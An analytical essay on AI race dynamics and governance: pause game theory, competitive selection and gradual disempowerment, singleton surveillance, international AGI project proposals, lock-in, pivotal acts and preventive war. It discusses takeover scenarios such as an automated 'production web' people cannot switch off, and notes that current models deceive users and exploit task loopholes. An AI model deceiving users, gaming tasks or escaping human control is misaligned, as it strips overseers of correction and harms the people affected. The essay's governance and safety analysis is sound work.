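An online essay, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, offers a simple test of whether a joint pause is stable. It assumes that nothing changes if both sides pause, and that a side that builds superintelligence alone either wins or dooms everyone. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of doom is enough to make the pause stable. If doom is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough, and if the two are equally large, the chance has to be at least 50%. A side's fear of its rival winning doesn't affect this threshold, because neither side loses if both pause.

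A commenter on the essay points out that a political leader who expects to die of old age without superintelligence, and to live almost indefinitely with it, might accept a gamble that most citizens would refuse.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a moratorium on superintelligence. Drawing on surveys of AI researchers, it assumes that a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. In one case, two equally capable states compete for a winner-take-all prize, with little uncertainty about what it takes to succeed. By the paper's formulas, both states race if catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a coordination game, where each does better to match the other's choice, and above 8.9 each does better to pause whatever the other does. Doubling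 the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither state can then rely on racing to bring victory.

If one state is far ahead, the two may behave differently. When the leader's margin is twice what its rival could make up by cutting corners, the leader pauses even if the rival races, but the rival races unless catastrophe is at least about 3.9 times as bad as victory is good.

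These thresholds are probably too optimistic, because a state that "pauses" in this model can still win. Against an equal rival that races, it has an 18% chance of reaching superintelligence first and safely, so its caution lowers the overall danger. If it really stopped, it would have no such chance, and its rival would win at the same 15% risk. As in Tan's game, the risk of catastrophe would then be the same whether the state raced or stopped, so stopping would never be the better reply, however bad the catastrophe. The lower threshold also assumes that a joint pause ends in somebody's safe victory. If a pause only preserves the present situation, the essay's test applies, and at a 15% risk catastrophe has to be about 5.7 times as bad as victory is good. Many people would say that extinction easily passes that test, but the people who decide may disagree.

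*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms choosing how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. The firms have more reason to hold back when the hazard is greater, safety research advances faster, or they are more patient. Evenly matched firms pause when their systems are only modestly more capable than current safety research can handle, but race when the systems are far beyond that point, so a pause may have to begin early. Both firms racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research advances very fast.

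Secrecy has different effects in different models. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are more careful when they don't know one another's skill, while *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a result by Fudenberg and Koh that hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slower pace. The first result concerns teams that have no agreement. Parties to an agreement need to know whether the others are keeping it, so verification becomes central.

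There is little evidence from real people. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development. The experiment did not find the preregistered difference between risk levels. Under Tan's theory, higher risk should make little difference, but a single experiment that finds no effect is weak support for it.

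### The case against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that people who favour a race have misjudged its gains and losses. If AI development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities are of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a system fails them. Even a perfect solution to alignment would leave other dangers, including misuse and war.

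Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that winning may be worth less than it seems, because a small lead might not let the winner dominate anyone and espionage could make a large lead hard to keep.

They illustrate the argument with a table of payoffs. Joint restraint is worth 3 to each side, and a side that holds back alone gets 0. Their arguments lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, and of a mutual race from 2 to 1. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is strictly true, but with these numbers racing is still as good as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races. Their case therefore also depends on the claim that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. They support this claim by arguing that no true race to AGI was under way in 2025, and that a country which started one out of fear could bring about what it feared.

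In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that asks the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Fortune (2026). They said that competitive pressure prevents any company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* treats this as a prisoner's dilemma, but the statement fits a coordination game equally well, since in both games everyone prefers joint restraint to a joint race. Only in a prisoner's dilemma would a company still race if it were sure that the others had stopped, and the companies' public pleas can't show whether they would.

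### What selection favours

Even if the race never happened and every AI did what its owner wanted, competition would determine which firms, states and AI systems grow. It could still lead to Assadi's "evolutionary future", which almost nobody would have chosen.

In *The future of human evolution*, Bostrom imagines digital minds that can copy themselves and change their own design. Some spend part of their time on friendship, art and play, while others only work. People have kept these activities partly because they were useful, for instance to impress a mate or an ally. If easier ways to impress others replace them, the minds that only work will earn more and make more copies. Minds might also hand one mental task after another to standard software, until a thriving economy contains nobody who experiences anything. The minds that resist this would become a steadily smaller share of the population.

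In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a scenario in which companies automate their management because automated competitors are faster. These companies begin to trade mostly with one another, in dealings too quick and complex for regulators to follow. By the time people understand that this "production web" doesn't serve them, they depend on it for their basic needs and can't switch it off. It eventually uses up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. Critch stresses that the outcome hardly depends on which companies take part, because if one refuses to automate, another takes its customers.

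*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that institutions have served people as well as they have partly because they needed people. Employers needed workers, and governments needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who could strike, emigrate or rebel. If AI does all this work, a government can raise revenue by taxing machines and use them to enforce its laws, so it has much less reason to listen to its citizens. Economic power could then buy political influence, which could weaken the rules that keep people involved in the economy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count this process among the catastrophic risks of AI and point out that it could happen even if each system follows its user's intentions.

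The speed of selection depends on the difference in growth rates. Suppose firms without human oversight make up 1% of an economy and grow by 5% a year, while the rest grow by 3%. They would take about 240 years to make up half of the economy. If AI raises these rates to 30% and 10%, they would take only about 28 years. These figures are illustrative and assume oversight always slows a firm down. A firm whose unsupervised systems make expensive mistakes might grow more slowly than its cautious competitors. But as AI becomes more reliable than the people who check it, human approval is likely to slow firms down more and prevent fewer errors.

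In a 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the worry that beings who care only about expansion will eventually outcompete those who also care about anything else. One reply, known as strategy-stealing, is that someone with good values can keep up with a ruthless competitor by copying its strategy, saving and expanding just as hard, and use the gains for good things later. But this works only if the ruthless strategy is open to everyone. People who want to stay biological, keep their land or approve important decisions themselves can't copy a competitor that does none of these things. They also can't postpone some needs, such as clean air, until the competition is over.

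### Second chances and slack

In a world where power is spread across many AIs, a flawed system may do limited harm, and its makers can learn from it before they build the next one. Researchers learned much of what they know about aligning today's language models by working with earlier ones, and they could hardly have worked it out before such models existed. This is an important advantage over a world that one AI controls. If the first superintelligence takes over everything, its makers have to get its goals right at the first attempt, which engineers almost never manage with anything complicated. When there are many AIs, weaker parties can also combine against any that grows too strong. And if no one can take everything, a developer that comes second loses some business rather than its independence, so it has less reason to race.

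Learning from repeated failures works only if the failures are survivable, which depends partly on whether defence can keep up with attack, and if someone wants to correct them. It is therefore a good remedy for accidents but a poor one for harmful changes that competition favours. When an AI deletes a customer's files, its maker loses money and fixes the fault. But when an AI lets a company dismiss its human supervisors and double its profits, developers can make money by extending that ability, so the next generation will have more of it.

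Selection has limits, however. Societies have competed for centuries while keeping plenty of slack, meaning resources they can spend on things other than winning. In 1847 Britain limited women and teenagers in its textile mills to ten hours' work a day, although foreign mills had no such limit, and its cotton industry went on to lead the world for decades. Rich countries today pay for pensions, museums and long holidays, and their neighbours have not absorbed them. A competitor can survive without being the most efficient if it is productive enough to support itself and strong enough to deter an attack.

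Those who expect gradual disempowerment reply that Britain's workers could campaign for shorter hours because the mills couldn't run without them, and that better-rested workers made up some of the lost time. If people contribute nothing to production, they lose that bargaining power, and time spent on them brings producers nothing in return. The history of slack shows that large inefficiencies can survive competition, but all of that evidence comes from economies that needed people.

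### One authority or a few shared rules

In a coordination game, an agreement doesn't need an enforcer, because nobody who trusts the others gains by breaking it. In a prisoner's dilemma, it needs a penalty, though perhaps only a modest one. When acceleration costs 1 in the table above, a fine of more than 1 makes joint care stable, and a fine of more than 2 makes care the better choice whatever the rival does. But the winner of an AI race might be impossible to punish, so the others would have to detect the violation and respond before the race ended, whether by sanctions, sabotage or racing themselves.

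An agreement also becomes more fragile as more parties join. Suppose a country needs to be two-thirds sure that nobody else is racing. A single rival would have to be 67% reliable, but if there were ten independent rivals, any one of which could ruin the agreement, each would have to be 96% reliable. A few shared rules may therefore be enough while only two or three powers can build the most advanced systems, but may fail once dozens can.

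Selection calls for rules that are each milder but have to last as long as the competition does. In the slower example, an annual levy of about 2% of assets on firms without human oversight would cancel their growth advantage. National governments impose comparable costs on polluters. But a state that refuses to charge the levy will attract the firms and grow faster, so the competition moves from companies to states. Rendall and colleagues note that regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom, but that this is hard beyond the borders of a sovereign state. Bostrom's argument for a singleton is strongest when applied to this competition between states.

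Even so, selection takes time, which gives other states a chance to respond. In the faster example, a bloc of states that abandoned human oversight would take about 14 years to grow from 1% of the world economy to 10%. Throughout that time, the other states' combined economy would be at least nine times as large as the bloc's, and they could refuse to trade with it or sell it chips. They could do this without a common government if they noticed in time and if few of them were tempted to join the bloc. The danger is greater if the state that abandons oversight is already the largest economy, because the others may not be able to penalize it effectively.

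## How a singleton would detect and stop dangerous AI

To keep the world safe from AI, a singleton would have to detect dangerous projects, tell them apart from harmless ones, and stop them before the damage became irreversible. It would also have to prevent anyone from growing strong enough to defy it. It could fail by taking a year to act on what perfect surveillance revealed, or by acting quickly against the wrong laboratory.

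### Policing people and governing states

Bostrom describes a "semi-anarchic default condition" in which the world lacks two capacities. "Preventive policing" would reliably stop individuals and small groups, including people no punishment would deter. "Global governance" would make states cooperate even if they had strong reasons to cheat on agreements or refuse to sign them.

Bostrom calls his example of extreme preventive policing the "high-tech panopticon". Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. He gave the tag an Orwellian name on purpose. AI would interpret the recordings in real time and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could question the wearer or send a police unit or a drone. Software would blur intimate body parts and could hide faces and names until investigators need them. Encryption would not prevent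 monitoring, because the tags would record what people type and what appears on their screens.

Bostrom calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover everyone for less than 1% of world output. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is an assumption, not the price of a working design, but Bostrom thinks the system would probably pay for itself at that price by reducing ordinary crime.

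Reliability may be a bigger problem than cost. Suppose 8,000 people want to destroy civilization, and the system catches 99% of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the world's other 8 billion people. It would miss 80 plotters and flag 8 million innocent people, most of whom would only have to answer an officer's questions. Civilization might survive if each of the 80 could destroy one city, but probably not if each could release a germ that kills billions. To have a 90% chance of catching all 8,000, the system could miss only about one plotter in 76,000 on average.

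The panopticon watches people, but an AI system could train or modify another AI in a data centre with nobody present. To stop dangerous AI, a singleton would have to watch computers too.

The two capacities help with different vulnerabilities:

| Vulnerability | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction becomes easy for individuals (Type 1) | Essential | Needed if some states refuse to police their citizens |
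| A few powerful actors have reasons to do something devastating (Type 2a) | Little direct help | Essential |
| Many actors each do a little harm (Type 2b) | Ordinary enforcement is usually enough | Needed to make every state take part |
| An honest mistake (Type 0) | No help | Little help |

Better domestic policing might make conflict between states worse. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. Preventing some dangers requires both domestic policing and global governance. If one malicious person could start a pandemic that kills billions, a country that refused to monitor its citizens, even to uphold a constitutional right to privacy, would endanger everyone.

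Bostrom worries that such powers could help despots suppress rebellion, and that a world government would be a single point of failure. Waiting to build the system until a threat appears is also risky, because building it might take many years and a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. One compromise is to build the system early and keep most of it switched off, although this creates what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". To make abuse harder, the system could require consent from several independent parties before it operates and show each official only the information needed for a decision. He leaves open how well these safeguards would work in practice.

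### A world government or an AI enforcer

Bostrom imagines a world government ordering every state to dismantle its nuclear arsenal, inspecting as intrusively as necessary, and perhaps keeping some weapons of its own in case anyone tried to rebuild. It could handle AI in much the same way, by inspecting data centres, shutting down forbidden projects, and perhaps keeping the most capable systems for itself. People could challenge its decisions in court or vote its leaders out, but courts and elections are slow. The government would have to act before a frontier model finished training, because training can take months but copying the finished model may take only hours.

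An aligned superintelligence could act faster than any official and might be better at judging another AI. But even the unobtrusive enforcer Bostrom imagines, which upholds only a few background conditions, might have to watch constantly. To find a hidden project, it might need as much information as the panopticon collects, although no human would have to see the recordings.

That would protect people from prying officials, but it would leave them dependent on the AI's alignment. Even an AI with the single task of preventing dangerous AI would have to decide what counts as dangerous, and it might conclude that a university course or an election was dangerous.

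### A monopoly on frontier AI

Other proposals would centralize only the most advanced AI development and leave the rest of government unchanged. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a highly secure institution with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Member states would order cloud companies to block any other training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of AI training. Member states would also track advanced chips and restrict exports of the equipment that makes them.

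MAGIC's researchers would start with systems about as capable as the best models of 2023 and try to build equally capable but safer designs. They would move on to more capable systems only after proving the existing ones safe. Hausenloy and colleagues think testing finished systems is not enough, because an AI might become dangerous during training. They admit diverse research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and suggest that a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories could replace the single site. They do not address whether governments would agree to these plans.

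*Taking control* (2023) would also task MAGIC with preventing illegal AI development elsewhere. But in Hausenloy and colleagues' plan, the member states enforce the ban at home and check one another's compliance. Unless MAGIC had its own means of enforcement, it would begin as a treaty between independent powers. It might become a singleton later if it built an AI that could overrule its members.

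*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes a different and more detailed plan for an "Intelsat for AGI", modelled on the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The suggested founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. Its members would need permission for any other training run above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's limit.

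The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore veto any major decision, as could any four of the other eight founders together. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which describes most of its research as work in progress, argues that influence over a few such decisions would secure most of the benefits of an international project.

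The plan also has physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI), and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. If American forces seized the data centres on their own territory, they would not automatically get a working model. But the United States would still have many of the engineers and might be able to train a new model, so the safeguards are more likely to delay a takeover than to prevent it.

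Outsiders that stayed below the limit would receive a share of the profits, access to some of the project's AI, and promises that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that exceeded it would lose all AI-related trade. These incentives might persuade a country that imports its chips, but they would not physically stop one that can make its own. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), by Belfield, has a similar gap before its fifth and last phase, because it leaves agreements with adversaries until then.

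Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) presents the satellite network as proof that countries can jointly own a strategically important technology. But Intelsat did not have to be the only such network. The Soviet Union and its allies set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, and both systems worked. A rival is more dangerous in the case of superintelligence, because a second project could cause a catastrophe rather than just take some of the first one's customers.

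Countries that can't build frontier AI might welcome a joint project. According to *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025), they otherwise have to either depend on American or Chinese systems or limit their use of those systems and become weaker. A monopoly would ease this dilemma if it gave these countries real influence, but would make their dependence permanent if it gave them only access.

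The arrangements divide the work as follows:

| Arrangement | Who sees | Who decides | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| World government | Its inspectors and police | Its officials, legislature and courts | Its own forces |
| Minimal AI enforcer | The AI | The AI, within the goals its makers gave it | The AI |
| MAGIC | Member states and cloud companies | The consortium, under a treaty | Member states |
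| Intelsat for AGI | The project and its members | The United States on ordinary matters, a supermajority on major ones | Members, mainly by restricting trade |

Only the world government and the AI enforcer are clearly singletons. The two monopolies could prevent many dangerous projects without being singletons, as long as their strongest members kept cooperating.

A ban could also be enforced without a singleton. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that forbids all training above 10^24 FLOP and monitors runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, and inspectors would check how they were used. The coalition would respond to violations with sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt the offending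 project. The arrangement would be multipolar, because both powers would keep their own means of checking the other, but it would do much of the monitoring and enforcement that a singleton would do.

### How much would it have to watch?

The amount of surveillance a singleton would need depends on the smallest project that could cause a catastrophe. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and a training run uses 40% of that capacity for 100 days.

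| Size of training run | Chips needed | What the authority would have to find |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | About 290,000 | An enormous data centre, or several linked ones |
| 10^24 FLOP | About 290 | A server room |
| 10^22 FLOP | About 3 | A single machine |

A project with 290,000 chips might use 400 megawatts of electricity, which is hard to hide. The authority could look for it using satellite images, electricity records and chip sales records, and most people would never notice. To find projects with 290 chips, it would need a register of chips and the right to inspect ordinary businesses. If three chips were enough to build dangerous AI, it would have to monitor homes or control what every powerful computer could do, which would be much closer to the panopticon.

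With only a few large projects to watch, the authority could also judge each one more carefully. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes giving an international project a monopoly only on training that is both very large and aimed at dangerous abilities, such as automating AI research, designing chips and creating engineered pathogens. Other companies could still build large systems for forecasting, education or policy advice. Few companies could afford such large training runs, so the project could audit each company repeatedly and place supervisors inside it.

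A reader of that proposal objected that it would be hard to define AI that can "meaningfully" do AI research. Forethought had already compared the rule to laws against financial fraud, which work without a precise list of every fraudulent act. A more serious difficulty, which Forethought acknowledges, is that someone might cheaply modify a permitted model to do prohibited things. The monopoly would then control the expensive part of the work but not the modification that makes the model dangerous.

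Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same hardware. If the computing needed for a given ability fell sixfold each year, a system that once took 10^27 FLOP would take 10^24 after just under four years, and 10^22 less than three years later. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the legal limit as this happened, but each reduction would bring more people under surveillance. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, which might slow the decline. To enforce those restrictions, however, the coalition would have to monitor people's ideas by interviewing researchers and relying on whistleblowers, which is harder and more intrusive than counting chips.

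Controlling chips could therefore replace mass surveillance for some years, but it could replace it permanently only if catastrophic AI always required a lot of hardware, and nobody knows whether it will. A singleton might also tolerate small illegal projects if its own, much larger AI could reliably defend against them.

Controls on other equipment would reduce some dangers. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that customers would not need their own synthesis machines. An AI on a laptop might still design a lethal germ, but its user would have to get the DNA from a supplier. Controls on chips and laboratories could provide much of the panopticon's protection against engineered pandemics. They would provide less protection against an AI that attacks other computers, since it needs no laboratory.

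### Why such an order could last

A singleton can provide durable security only if it survives. Governments change partly because their founders die, their officials come to want different things, and their soldiers sometimes refuse to fire. Bostrom suggested in 2005 that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies might let a singleton suppress internal challenges forever.

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky called his own earlier discussion of societies that might stay stable for billions of years "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, later made the technical case much more fully. The paper, which Forethought dates to October 2022, argues that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve detailed goals and build an institution that pursued them for millions of years, and perhaps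 trillions. Most of the world's economic and military powers would have to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. This is a claim about what is possible, and such an institution could preserve terrible goals as easily as good ones.

The argument starts with storage. A computer can keep many copies of a file, compare them, and repair any that differ from the majority. Suppose each copy has an independent 1% chance of being corrupted each year. With three copies, the chance that most are corrupted in the same year is about 0.03%. With 21 copies, it is about 3 in 100 quadrillion, so the file would almost certainly survive for a trillion years. Keeping the copies in many places would also protect the file from local disasters.

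This is the strongest part of the argument, but a text's interpretation can change even if its wording is preserved. Much of the wording of the American Constitution is unchanged since 1788, yet judges now read it very differently. Finnveden and colleagues suggest also preserving minds that could explain what the founders meant, such as AI systems or detailed computer simulations of human brains. That would prevent much of the drift in interpretation, though even a preserved founder might have no clear opinion about a situation nobody had imagined.

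The institution would also need loyal staff. AI workers would not age, and their managers could copy the reliable ones and restore earlier versions of any that changed. They would have no families to protect and no need to recruit successors who might disagree with them. But copying a model also preserves its faults, so the original version would have to be loyal. Scher and colleagues point out that current models still deceive users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts.

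Restoring old versions also has a drawback, because a police force that never learned would eventually face criminals who had learned. If the AI staff keep learning, each update could change their goals. If they are updated once a year and each update has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a harmful change that nobody notices, the chance of at least one such change in a million years is 63%. Several reviewers could reduce this risk, but copies of the same AI might all overlook the same mistake.

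Finally, no outsider could be strong enough to overthrow the institution. A singleton with most of the world's chips and the best AI would have a large advantage over any challenger on Earth, and could use it to stop others from catching up. This argument is more convincing if a serious challenge requires a huge data centre than if it requires only one brilliant idea and a few ordinary computers. In the second case, the singleton's survival would depend on the same surveillance it needs to prevent a catastrophe.

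These arguments make a very long-lived singleton plausible once reliably aligned AI exists, but they don't show that anyone can build one with present methods. A lasting ban on dangerous AI would not require the rest of the government to be permanent. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) recommends that the first AGI project have a temporary constitution, because people could design a better one later with AI's help. Under the Intelsat plan, members would have to agree on a replacement within five years of AGI's arrival, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Until they did, the strongest member could demand better terms or leave.

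## How a singleton could form, and the risk of war on the way

A singleton offers no protection while it is forming, and an attempt to create one could start the war its founders wanted to prevent. The earlier comparison with a plural world assumed a 20% chance of disaster during this period. The actual chance would depend on who formed the singleton, how they did it, and whether states that expected to lose their independence would fight to stop it.

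### Consent, growth and force

States could found a singleton by consent, as thirteen former colonies did on a much smaller scale when they adopted the American Constitution. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. But joining a singleton would require much more than restraint, because each power would have to give up its means of resistance before it knew how the new authority would treat it. If one major power refused, the others would have to force it to join or leave it outside, where it might build the forbidden technology.

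A state could also outgrow all the others. Suppose a country produces a quarter of the world's output, and the rest of the world grows by 3% a year. If AI let that country grow by 20% a year, it would produce 90% of world output after about 22 years. If its economy doubled every year, it would take about five years. Other countries might come to depend on it so heavily that they accepted its rules without a fight. But wealth alone does not make a singleton, because a much poorer country with nuclear missiles can still refuse to obey. Rivals would also see the growth coming and might act before it finished.

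A quicker route is to gain a technological lead in secret and then make demands that nobody can refuse. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes two versions. In one, a nuclear power builds superintelligence before anyone finds out. In the other, its rivals discover the project but accept token concessions because they underestimate the danger, and the project uses the extra months to finish. As a precedent for such slowness, the forecast cites the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, which foreign governments did not inspect until two years after a defector revealed it.

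A state can coerce others without fighting if they believe that resistance is hopeless, but they may be hard to convince. Showing them how its new weapons work helps them develop countermeasures, but they may think it is bluffing if it shows them nothing.

If threats failed, the leader could try conquest. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that the military advantages of getting AGI first are easy to overstate, because armies adapt to each other and AGI would meet many of the same obstacles that already make decisive victories between great powers rare. This is a good argument about battlefield combat, but it is less reassuring if an AI could bypass the battlefield by breaking into an enemy's command systems.

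Coercion and conquest both depend on winning a race. Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States risks not only war and loss of control, but also losing the race to another country. Katzke and Futerman also warn of damage to liberal democracy at home. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* puts the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe at one in four for an attempt at domination by one nation, and three in four for an attempt at a multipolar outcome. These are one forecaster's guesses, based mostly on the expectation that a racing nation would neglect safety or misuse its power.

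### Pivotal acts

An AI developer might act without any government. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that the first group to align a powerful AI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", which would stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips used to train most AI. He does not recommend this particular act, but uses it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be. He thinks any AI that could stop everyone else would be powerful enough to be dangerous.

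Burning the chips once would not create a singleton, because factories could replace them within a few years. The developer would have to use those years to arrange something better, or else keep destroying new chips. If it kept destroying them and nobody could stop it, it would effectively be a singleton, because it would be deciding what every country was allowed to build.

Andrew Critch, who described the "production web", objected in two essays in 2022 that such a plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. A company that intends to shut down its competitors by force gives them reason to race it and governments reason to seize it. Its employees also have reason to fear one another, since any of them might decide that it is time to act. Critch also denies that the world's need for a decisive change means one group must make it. For example, developers could show people how dangerous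 the technology is, and governments could then use their legal powers to control it.

The unilateralist's curse applies here too. If several companies could each carry out a pivotal act, the first to do so would probably be the one that most overestimated how well it had aligned its AI. A nuclear power whose computers caught fire might also assume an enemy had attacked. Critch's alternative avoids these dangers but needs governments to act in time, and Yudkowsky expects them to fail.

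### Why a state might attack before it falls behind

War is destructive, so two states that both know how a war would probably end should be able to agree on a similar division of what they are disputing without fighting. The political scientists James Fearon, in 1995, and Robert Powell, in 2006, explained why even rational and well-informed states may fail to reach such an agreement. A state that is growing stronger cannot guarantee that it won't demand more later, so a declining rival may fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

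Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The winner of a war takes the prize in both periods, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. State A would win a war now with probability 0.8, but its rival, B, is about to build superintelligence, which would reduce A's chance to 0.05. If A fights now, its expected payoff is 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5.

B could try to avoid war by giving A the whole first-period prize, worth 1. But in the second period B could expect 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 from fighting, so it would accept no less, leaving at most 0.15 for A. The best peace A can count on is therefore worth 1.15, which is less than it expects from war, so A fights.

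Both states would prefer a binding deal. If B could guarantee A 0.6 in the second period, A would get 1.6 in total and B would get 0.4, which is more than the 0.3 that B can expect from a war now. But once B had superintelligence, nobody could make B keep that promise. A singleton could enforce such promises, but the states trying to form a singleton don't have one yet.

War becomes irrational if the shift in power is small enough. If A's later chance of winning is 0.5 rather than 0.05, B can expect only 0.4 from fighting later. A can then keep up to 0.6 in the second period, so peace is worth up to 1.6 to A, and A has no reason to attack. With the other numbers unchanged, A keeps the peace as long as its later chance of winning is at least 0.4.

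### How likely is a preventive attack?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) set out a framework for judging whether AGI would tempt states to attack in this way. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes its four variables: the kind of power shift a state expects, how well preventive strategies would work, how much the state would lose by using them, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway. Each has a counterpart in the example, and changing any one of them can restore peace.

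| Change to the example | Value to A of fighting now | Best peace A can expect | Does A attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 1.15 | Yes |
| Smaller shift: A's later chance of winning is 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.60 | No |
| Less effective attack: A's chance now is 0.6 | 1.10 | 1.15 | No |
| Costlier war: each side loses 0.4 | 1.20 | 1.45 | No |
| Friendlier rival: 60% likely to leave A 0.8 of the later prize | 1.50 | 1.54 | No |

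Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The paper's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. The example suggests one reason. A state that already has AGI might win now with probability 0.95. If its chance will drop to 0.5 once its rival catches up, war is worth 1.8 and peace at most 1.6, so it attacks. When the state's chance of winning now was 0.8, a drop to 0.5 was not enough to make it attack.

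Rendall and colleagues also see reasons for doubt. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not eliminate a rival's AI programme. The two leading countries both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either bombing the other over research that looks harmless, but it might not look harmless if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might take that risk again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. An AI race could also make a crisis over Taiwan, the source of a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war.

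Leaders act on what they believe AI can do, and they may be wrong. According to the RAND paper, as Clark quotes it, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Advisers who convince governments that AI will transform the world may therefore give them more reason to attack. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty might intensify the pressure to act, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger of unknown size.

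Exercises give some evidence that beliefs about AGI affect how aggressively people respond to a rival. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which participants advised the American president. They first learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company claimed to have reached it. Participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to reach it recommended a more aggressive response, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. *Seeing the future of AI* (Axios, 2025) reports that in *Intelligence Rising*, a game about the AI race, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop whoever is ahead. But players risk nothing when they order an attack, so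 the games are better evidence that beliefs affect advice than of how often real leaders would attack.

Experts also disagree about whether a faster race would be more dangerous. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close their rivals are to AGI, so a quick and open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed makes countries and companies cut corners. Openness would help only if it revealed something reassuring. A government that learned its rival was three months from superintelligence might be more inclined to attack than one that didn't know how close its rival was.

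In the same collection, Karl Mueller describes three ways a state can avert an attack on its AI programme: protect its facilities so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals. Retaliation is difficult after a cyberattack or act of sabotage that nobody can trace. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, favour protection. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. In the example, this would make an attack less effective and the shift in power smaller. But data centres dispersed and hardened against bombs may be harder to inspect, or to shut down if their AI goes wrong.

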